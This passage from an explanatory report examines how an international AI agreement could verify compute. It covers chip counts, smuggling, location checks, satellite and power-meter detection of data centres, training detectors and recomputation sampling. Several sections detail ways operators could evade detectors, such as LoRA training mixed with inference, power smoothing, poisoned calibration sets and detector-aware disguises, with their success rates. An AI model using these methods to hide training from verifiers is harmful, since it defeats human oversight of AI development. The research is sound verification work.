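| Retired or destroyed | 0.8 | ± 0.2 | ± 0.05 |
| Unaccounted for | 0.4 | ± 1.04 | ± 0.12 |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With rough records, a gap of 400,000 chips isn't enough to raise suspicion, because the number missing could be anywhere from zero to 1.44 million. The upper figure would be enough for fourteen secret clusters of 100,000 chips each. With good records, the same gap means that between 280,000 and 520,000 chips are missing, and someone has to explain where they went.

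This method needs a level of accuracy that is very hard to achieve. A cluster of 100,000 chips is 0.5 per cent of the stock in the example, and one of 10,000 is 0.05 per cent. As the world builds more chips, the same percentage error hides a larger cluster.

Public data are not nearly that good. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch had traced the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller companies and unknown ones. Investigators could probably trace much of this, but the paper estimates that about a million would still be unaccounted for. That figure is a rough, and very high, upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

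Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected from its records. Japan later attributed most of the gap, which was enough for about 25 bombs, to calculation errors. A shortfall is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of cheating.

Inspectors should be especially suspicious of retirement records, because an operator can report a working chip as scrap. MIRI's draft would let governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction. Chips bought before the agreement are even harder to track, because sales records may cover only a few years and may list only the first buyer. But once inspectors track all new production, the operator of a secret cluster can't easily replace chips that fail.

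### What smuggling does to the count

The largest known errors in the count come from smuggling. The United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's AI compute.

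The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left legal supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both depend on guesses about undetected activity. Epoch's central assumption, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is that investigators and journalists have detected only about a quarter of the diverted chips.

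A few cases account for most of the known volume. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing the company's imports with the chips at its sites left about 50,000 unexplained, though Epoch allows that none of them may have gone to China.

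Smuggling would make a Chinese declaration very hard to judge. Declarations of 400,000 and of a million smuggled chips would both fall well within Epoch's range. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so the government could order their owners to register them without exposing anyone to punishment at home. The United States could encourage registration by promising not to use the register to prosecute the foreign suppliers. It would give up some enforcement of its export controls in return for a more accurate count.

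American export controls aren't a fair test of how well an agreement would track chips, because China never accepted them and had no reason to help. Under an agreement, Chinese police would also be looking for unregistered chips. But if the Chinese government itself wanted a secret stockpile, it could use the same smuggling networks, and its police wouldn't help find the chips.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

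Inspectors can count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A remote location check could do part of this work. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

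Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could use another machine to answer from the approved location. The check also cannot locate a chip that never replies, which might be in a secret cluster or might have been thrown away.

American lawmakers have taken up the idea as a way to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that could show which country a chip was in. Installation was optional, so honest data centres might use the software but smugglers would not.

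In China, the proposal has already caused distrust. In July 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. A location check controlled by an American company is unlikely to reassure Beijing, so an agreement would need a design that both sides had examined. The check would also need to be more precise, because export controls only require knowing whether a chip is in China, while an AI agreement requires knowing whether it is in a declared building. That would take a trusted server in or beside each declared building.

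### What satellites can find

Nearly all the electricity an AI data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use this equipment to find sites and estimate their size. They look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free, frequent, low-resolution images show when builders clear land and add roofs. Analysts then use sharper commercial images to count the fans on each cooling unit, and from that count they estimate the power of the equipment inside and the number of chips.

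Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much satellite images can reveal in a country that publishes little. In an image from 18 August 2026, Epoch AI found coloured streaks on the cooling fans of one building. A satellite may record each colour at a slightly different moment, so that only a spinning fan leaves streaks, and Epoch concluded that the building was running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on images, company disclosures and information about chips.

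Heat alone is a poor guide to compute. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1 kilowatt at a site full of H100s. A secret 10-megawatt site could therefore hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents or about 10,000, depending on whose chips it used.

The power estimates are fairly accurate where Epoch can check them. They have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values, although Epoch tuned its model on some of the same data. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an implausible figure for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

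By 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. This isn't a detection rate, because Epoch mostly tracks large sites that opened in 2024 or later and has not tried to find everything. Epoch also uses press releases and building permits, which the operator of a secret site would avoid creating, so the figure is little help in estimating how many hidden sites a government would find.

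The best available test of automated detection used a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes this difference to cooling equipment. A cooling tower at a compact 10-megawatt site stands out because only 3 per cent of smaller American commercial buildings have one. A 1-megawatt site would use chillers, which are common at hotels and supermarkets.

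AI helps most by searching places that people don't have time to search. Suppose software scans a million industrial buildings and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, giving analysts 1,000 false leads. If only 5 per cent of those also show the steady electricity use of a data centre, 50 remain, which analysts can investigate individually. Language models can also speed up document searches. Epoch already uses AI tools to find permits, then checks the permits against images.

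Outsiders have used satellite images to find sites that a government had not announced. Good Authority, a political science website, describes how images from the American company Planet, whose satellites photograph the Earth's land every day, revealed new Chinese missile silos. But missile silos have a recognisable layout, while a small data centre may look like any other building.

### Heat, electricity and paperwork

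Thermal images can show whether a suspicious building is in use. The British company SatVu says its images can resolve details 3.5 metres across by day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. Heat could help to find a disguised data centre, but many factories are hot too.

Electricity records can narrow the search because data centres draw power steadily through the night, when offices and shops use less. Size is again a problem because small data centres far outnumber large ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, in case one has become a data centre. No published study measures how often power-based detection of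 AI training gives a false alarm, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A foreign verifier also needs the local utility to supply honest records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. The verifier can check satellite images for large power lines and substations without relying on the utility. Burying the lines would take a long construction project, which satellite images could also show.

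Customs data, which Wasil and colleagues recommend checking, can reveal purchases of specialised components. Permits for backup generators often state how much power the generators can supply. A state that wants to hide a site can classify these records, so they are more useful against a company acting alone than against a government.

A state can also hide a site underground or disguise its cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines how detectable underwater data centres would be, which nobody had seriously investigated. *How to Catch a GPU* takes such concealment into account and concludes that secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the largest would be hard to hide.

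Satellite images could be false or unavailable. AI makes it easier to fabricate a convincing image, so a verifier should obtain the original data from several satellites with different owners. Governments can also cut off access for political reasons. In March 2025, the United States temporarily stopped Ukraine from getting commercial images through an American government programme. China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based only on images from American companies. MIRI's draft includes a promise, borrowed from Cold War treaties, not to interfere with the other side's satellites, which would let each government rely on its own.

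### People who know about a secret site

A secret data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers, chip suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom could report it even if satellites miss the building. If 500 people know about it and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 50 people, it is 10 per cent. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them very little.

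MIRI's draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. It leaves out payment, which could look like bribing citizens to betray their country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence as three layers of verification, with satellite images as a supplement. All three layers could start without new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes disclosure.

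Intelligence agencies can succeed where public methods fail. American, British and French agencies watched Iran build a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom for years before their governments exposed it in September 2009, when it was not yet operating. Agencies would have less time to find an AI cluster, since a data centre is faster to build and the operator can start training as soon as the chips are running. Agencies may also hesitate to reveal evidence that would expose a source, which makes it harder to persuade other governments or to justify a challenge inspection.

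### Many small sites

A cheater could train a model across several small clusters instead of hiding one large one. The sites work separately for a while and then combine their results, which greatly reduces the data they have to exchange. The company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way in 2024, using machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have needed approval under MIRI's draft but was well below the draft's threshold for a ban.

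Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would together match a cluster of 100,000, minus any efficiency lost to slow connections between them. Each site would use about 5 megawatts, making it too small for Clymer's classifier to find, but would need its own building, staff and power supply. If the verifier had only a 5 per cent chance of discovering any one site, and the chances were independent, it would have a 64 per cent chance of discovering at least one. That chance would be lower if all the sites used the same disguise, although finding one might then expose the rest.

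Splitting chips across sites doesn't hide them from the stock balance, because a hundred thousand missing chips leave the same gap in the count whether they are in one building or twenty. The threat of distributed training therefore makes good factory and sales records more useful than better satellites.

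## Telling from physical signals whether chips are training a model

A verifier with a complete register would know where the chips are, but not what they are doing. To enforce a rule that restricts training but allows inference, the verifier must also be able to tell the two apart. In 2026 several research groups tried to do this by measuring the chips' electricity use, which reveals few of the operator's secrets.

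### Why training looks different from inference

When a language model answers a question, data pass through its layers in one direction, which engineers call a forward pass. Training also starts with a forward pass, then adds two stages. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. In the optimiser update, it makes those changes.

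The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). An operator can spread this energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it. The optimiser update is shorter but easier to recognise. The chip probably spends most of that stage moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

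When a large cluster trains a model, its total power draw also rises and falls with each training step, roughly once a second. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then pause to exchange results before any of them can start the next step. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 megawatts while they communicate. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the chips handle them in constantly changing batches.

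Some inference resembles training. Before a chatbot starts writing an answer, it processes the whole prompt at once. This stage, called prefill, keeps the chip's arithmetic units very busy. Writing the answer, a stage called decode, depends more on memory speed. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip and found that 35 per cent had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. A detector therefore has to use how the signal changes over time as well as its average level.

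### Reading the chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and a few other measurements. Rahman of MIRI and Tajdari of the University of Virginia recorded nine of these measurements once a second on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200 used in data centres. Their 1,404 runs included ordinary training, chatbots, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, to 30-second samples.

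The forest classified 98.2 per cent of samples correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. At that rate, there would be far too many false alarms for inspectors to investigate every flagged sample. The forest was also more than 99 per cent accurate on each type of chip that the researchers had left out of the fitting. This would help a verifier that couldn't collect examples from every new model of chip. But all nine types came from Nvidia, so the result may not hold for Huawei's chips, which an agreement with China would also have to cover.

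Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing detector, and refitted the detector with the new examples. The first detector, fitted only to undisguised work, missed one type of disguise completely. Once a detector had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

A real verifier would also face disguises it had never seen. To estimate how well it would detect them, the researchers left out one family of disguises at a time, fitted the detector to the rest and tested it on the missing family. In the rounds where the evader had no access to the detector's workings, the detector caught 95 per cent of the unseen disguises on average. It did worst on a disguise from the last round, when the evader did have access, catching only about 43 per cent. That disguise combined a large amount of inference with low-rank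 adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model instead of the whole model.

All these figures hold only if the readings are genuine. The operator normally controls the software that reports them, so the operator could send the verifier yesterday's inference readings while the chip trained a model. To prevent this, the chip would need a protected way to take, sign and send each reading, along with a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari leave building such a system to hardware engineers.

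Measuring power outside the chip can also help reveal disguised workloads. In tests on a desktop computer, some disguises made the main processor work hard, which didn't show in the graphics chip's readings but did show in those from a cheap smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts during those disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

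### Clamping a probe around the power cable

An outside probe removes the need to trust the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 openly available language models during inference and three kinds of training, for five seconds at a time and at about ten million measurements a second. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models excluded from the data used to fit it.

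The probe didn't need to take measurements so often. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256, accuracy was still about 95 per cent. A slower probe could matter to an operator worried about secrets, because other researchers have used physical traces of computation to recover a model's structure and even its parameters. The parties could agree on the slowest probe that is still accurate enough to detect training, which would presumably reveal less.

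Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four types of disguise. The detection figures below are 95 per cent ranges across the 17 models. The slowdown figures are the lowest and highest for the four models whose training speeds the paper lists.

| Disguise | Caught by a detector fitted to no disguises | Caught by a detector fitted to the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
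| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

An operator that loses 28 per cent of its training speed needs about 1.4 times as long to finish, and one that loses 69 per cent needs more than three times as long. LoRA, the disguise that was hardest to catch, changes only a small part of a model, so it is better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one.

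This disguise was hard for the detector to catch because the optimiser update took up only about 1 per cent of each recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a separate test for the brief dip in power that the update causes. This raised detection to at least 98 per cent when the detector had been trained on the other three disguises, but it also caused some extra false alarms on new recordings.

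The study used one chip, and the researchers chose the disguises themselves. Using such probes would require physical access to the operator's machines and probably a permanent presence on site. If each chip needed its own probe, a large data centre would need tens of thousands, all protected against tampering.

### Fitting a monitor only to permitted work

A classifier learns from examples of cheating, so it can fail when someone invents a new way to cheat. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that the verifier instead record what the declared work looks like on the operator's chips and later flag anything that looks different. Tom Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tested this idea in November with the same type of chip and sensor as Gargiulo and Kulp.

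Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a monitor to recordings of a chip running inference (prefill and decode) and sitting idle. The monitor scored each five-second sample on how much it differed from those recordings, and raised an alarm when three of five successive samples scored above a threshold. Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, by alternating training with inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds among the episodes that set off a new alarm.

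The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This helps fill the lack of published false alarm rates for detecting training from power, which Ansari had noted. The rate is not yet a reliable estimate, because the chip was idle for most of that time. It ran inference for only 29 minutes, and although the monitor raised no alarms then, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

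A conventional classifier also caught all 188 episodes, but Kimpson's method has the advantage that the verifier doesn't have to anticipate the disguise or rely on a detector fitted on other machines. To show how badly a detector can transfer between machines, Kimpson applied two classifiers built with Gargiulo and Kulp's method to the new recordings. The classifier fitted to disguised training flagged all of the permitted prefill as training. The one fitted without disguises flagged little of the prefill but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in sampling and filtering between the two experiments may explain some of these errors.

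An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip was doing undeclared work. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. It also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every change to the model. The method therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare every type of work and explain any departure from the declaration. Kimpson's declaration covered one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip. A company that serves many models to millions of users would have far more to record.

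### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson's monitor learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings, and a second set determines its alarm threshold. Kimpson deliberately corrupted these sets to test whether a verifier would notice.

When Kimpson left the recording of the idle chip out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem at once and could add the missing recording.

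But when he left the idle chip out of the first set and kept it in the second, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms during permitted work. Idling now looked unfamiliar, so the threshold rose high enough to let it pass, and hidden training passed too. A verifier could not have recognized this failure from the lack of alarms, because a working monitor watching an honest operator would also raise none.

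Inspectors can check for silent failures by having the chip run a known training job and confirming that the alarm goes off. Engineers call this a positive control. In Kimpson's experiment, the working monitor flagged every sample of ordinary training and the silent one flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have exposed the failure.

The same test can miss a silent failure that an operator causes on purpose. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the samples in the second set would score above it. If about 5 per cent of those samples secretly come from training, they get the highest scores and the threshold rises to their level. Kimpson found that this was enough to hide a run in which training and inference shared a chip. But the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, which looks much less like permitted work, so inspectors who tested it only with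 ordinary training would conclude that it worked.

A good test signal therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier still needs a collection of disguised training runs to achieve this, even though the monitor was fitted without any. Inspectors also need to be present when the operator makes the original recordings, just as warhead inspectors need to know that the reference warhead they compare a weapon with is not a fake. The recordings need to be spread over several days, because in a rough check, a monitor using a reference recorded in one session flagged 29 per cent of ordinary decode on other days.

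### Metering a whole data centre

One meter where power enters a data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether such a meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. Companies keep power records from whole facilities private, so the researchers simulated them. Their model of power use during training came from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which built it from published measurements to study effects on the grid. They wrote their own model for inference and have not checked it against real recordings.

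The rhythm of training steps is hard to follow because it drifts. Each step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested cable can change the pace for minutes or hours. A simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of simulated runs when the pace was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then finds the strongest path across the pieces, allowing the frequency to change only gradually from one piece to the next. In five-minute recordings of undisguised training, it caught at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per recording.

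The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A new meter can easily do this, but the equipment already in a data centre may not. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where the power supplies in each rack report one-second averages every few seconds. In the simulation, averaging over one second cut detection to 32 per cent.

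The researchers tried eight kinds of disguise, including changing the timing of the steps, changing the shape of the power cycle and mixing training with other work. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The most effective version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from the same data. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, training with this version took 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality, and a version that hid training less well took 267 per cent more.

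A long run gives the verifier many chances to catch it. When the researchers combined evidence from a full day of recordings, they caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the most effective disguise, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. But 25 of the 200 disguised runs left so little evidence that this test would not have caught them however long it continued, so each new day is not an independent chance of detection, as with the monthly checks discussed earlier.

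The extra compute could matter as much as the detection rate. If an operator has a fixed number of chips, needing 93 per cent more compute lengthens a three-month breakout to almost six months. If a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of detection each month, as in the earlier example, this delay would be enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The comparison is tentative, since nobody has measured the extra compute needed on a frontier model.

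Permitted work can produce a rhythm similar to that of training. Servers that only process prompts, or that run a large batch of automated tests, may repeat the same operation in step. Some chips' power controls also oscillate whenever the load varies. Verifiers could list the known sources of these rhythms at each site, but an operator that knew the list could try to make its training resemble one of them.

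Equipment that smooths out power swings may be a bigger problem, and companies have good reasons to install it. Large swings can damage generators and other grid equipment, and some data centre projects have been refused permission because of them. Meta developed software that gives the chips extra work during pauses in training. According to Ardestani and colleagues, it "completely mitigated" the power pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. The software adds far less overhead than the disguise that worked best in the simulation, and an operator would have an innocent explanation for using it. Partly filling in the pauses did not hide training in the simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a site like Meta's to test their method on.

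Batteries can have the same effect. Jensen and colleagues at Stanford built a 10-kilowatt prototype that sits between a rack of chips and the rest of the building. When the rack's power draw suddenly drops by 80 per cent, the draw from the grid changes over tens of seconds. A verifier could instead meter the power between the batteries and the chips, or meter the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Moving the meter wouldn't help with software like Meta's, which makes the chips themselves draw steady power. A fast probe on each chip might still pick out the optimiser update, but the studies described here did not test that.

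Grid measurements might also help to find a training run spread over several sites. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) present a method that checks whether the power flowing through different substations rises and falls together, and can identify which substations are involved. It uses readings that utilities already take every second. They designed it to protect the grid and tested it on a simulated network with three data centres. A verifier could use it to look for signs that several sites were working on the same job. It would probably be less useful against sites that exchange results only occasionally, as in Prime Intellect's distributed training run, and smoothing their power use could hide the link altogether.

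### An operator that studies the detector

In the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's contest, the evader could examine the detector and adjust its training run in response. It escaped the existing detector up to 94 per cent of the time. Refitting the detector with examples of the new disguises brought detection back to 100 per cent, so the result depended on which side had adapted last.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. It might be the normal situation between the United States and China. Neither government is likely to accept monitoring software that it can't examine, and a government that has examined the software could help its own companies evade it. An agreement that fixed the detector's settings would make the verifier's commitment more believable, but it would also let an evader plan around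 settings that won't change.

The other detection studies tested weaker attempts at evasion. Kimpson did not tune any disguise to defeat the November monitor. In the data centre simulation, the operator knew how the detector worked but could choose only from the eight kinds of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four kinds. A state with skilled engineers and months to prepare could write its own low-level software for the chips, and none of these experiments tested that. The detection rates are therefore better evidence about a company using familiar methods than about a national programme.

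### How much hidden work a power reading can't rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the same three researchers' data centre simulation. It calculates the largest amount of hidden work a chip could do without making its total energy use suspicious. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times all the work the chip could do in its declared mode.

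The energy used by an arithmetic operation varies. In measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how many digits the chip used for each number. Even when the verifier knew the number format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two with the data. The meter measures only total energy, so a few high-energy operations can produce the same reading as many low-energy ones.

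Let D be the number of declared operations, and let r₁ and r₂ be the lowest and highest energy each could plausibly have used. E is the uncertainty about energy spent on anything other than computing, and c is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work can then be at most

[(r₂ − r₁)D + E] / c.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under these combined limits, the worst case for the verifier on the A100 occurs when the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The verifier is then uncertain about 143 watts of the power for declared work and 41 watts of overhead, or 184 watts in total. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that could power 3.6 × 10^14 hidden operations a second. This is more than the chip's declared maximum of 3.1 × 10^14 because the hidden work might use a simpler number format, which the chip processes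 twice as fast.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound, and the researchers do not claim that anyone could reach it. In a real test, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work. The worst case for this kind of meter is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

A verifier that knows more can lower the ceiling on hidden work. The last column of the table below applies each result to a site with 100,000 chips and gives the hidden work as the number of chips that could do it at full declared speed.

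| What the verifier knows, adding one item per row | Hidden work not ruled out | Chips at a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 116,000 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | 34,000 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as parts of a real language model | 0.071 | 7,100 |
| The chips were active throughout, so their overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 5,900 |

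These conditions are hard to meet. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing that speed is ready for use. Without such a method, the ceiling stays at about 1. The third row is based on measurements of two arrangements of a single layer from one language model, so a less demanding form of useful work would raise the ceiling again.

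Even 5,900 chips would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about two days if each performed 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier table of hidden clusters. They would need more than five years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed thresholds, so the same uncertainty might be tolerable under that threshold. The conversion also assumes that a result from single chips applies to a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a version of the result for many chips, because an operator could choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

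This result is compatible with the high detection rates because the detectors identify the kind of work, while the energy calculation estimates the amount of computing. The detectors use patterns over time, such as a dip during the optimiser update or a rhythm that repeats every second. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and Kimpson's monitor are designed to ignore the absolute size of the signal. The energy calculation uses the total and ignores the pattern. A monitor could therefore recognise training within seconds without establishing how much computing had taken place.

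How useful a training detector is depends on what the agreement prohibits. If a site may run only inference, evidence of any training is evidence of a violation, so a detector could be very useful by itself. Under a cap on training compute like the one in MIRI's draft, small training runs are legal, so a verifier that detected training would still need the operator's records, and a way to check them, to find out how large the run was.

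## Checking declared work against records and by running it again

The easiest evidence to get about the size of a training run is the records cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates these records "currently deployable", the highest of four readiness grades, above "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". But the operator writes the records itself, and a company that runs its own data centre may have no billing records.

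Recomputation is a stronger test than checking billing records, which an operator can easily make up. The verifier picks a random sample of the declared work, runs it again on trusted machines and checks whether the results match. A made-up output would not match the rerun.

### From a declaration to a comparison

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, outline a procedure for data centres that run chatbots and similar services:

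1. The parties put a network tap, a device that copies passing data, on every cable between the cluster and the outside world.
2. A processor behind the tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a digital fingerprint like those described earlier, and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator stores the data.
3. The operator keeps a list of which jobs account for which hashes. The hashes stop it from altering the data later.
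4. The verifier picks some of the recorded hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, along with the model and settings it used.
5. Machines at the facility confirm that the data produce the recorded hash, run the job again and compare the outputs. The verifier learns only whether they match.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of data, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the facility has to rerun both to check it. Covering fewer packets with each hash reduces the recomputation per check but gives the verifier more hashes to store. One hash could cover a month of traffic, but checking it would take a month of recomputation.

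Storing the data is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips serving users at full capacity would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it includes about 200 bytes of packaging around every token.

A matching sample shows that the cluster did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else. The verifier also has to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done over the same period. If the declared jobs would keep the cluster busy for only 60 per cent of the month, the other 40 per cent is unexplained even if every sample matches.

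### How many records to rerun

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If 1 per cent of the records are false, rerunning 300 random ones catches at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The size of the full log hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a verification system on the forum LessWrong, gives the odds for other sample sizes:

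| Records rerun | Chance of catching a false one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The rule determines how small a share of falsely declared work the verifier needs to catch. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1 per cent of the work is as much as 1,000 chips can do. As with hidden clusters, missing that much would be a serious gap under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP but a negligible one under a limit of 10^27. Deterrence may take fewer checks than near-certain detection. In the earlier example, a 40 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, and 51 checks would give the verifier that chance if the operator falsified 1 per cent of its records.

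The chance of detection can be much lower if records differ in size. Suppose one forbidden training run uses 1 per cent of a site's computing but appears as a single record in a log of a million. If a verifier checks 300 records picked at random, each equally likely, it has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding the run. If it instead picks records in proportion to the chip-hours they represent, the chance is 95 per cent again.

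Lost records create a similar loophole. If an operator could blame disk failures for the loss of 1 per cent of its records, it could hide 1 per cent of its work that way, so the agreement needs to limit such losses and count any excess as failed checks.

The comparison also has to be reliable. If reruns expose only 80 per cent of the false records they check, the 95 per cent chance of detection falls to 91 per cent. That loss is small, and false alarms matter more. If one accurate record in a thousand fails to match, a verifier that reruns 300 records a day will get about two false alarms a week from an honest operator.

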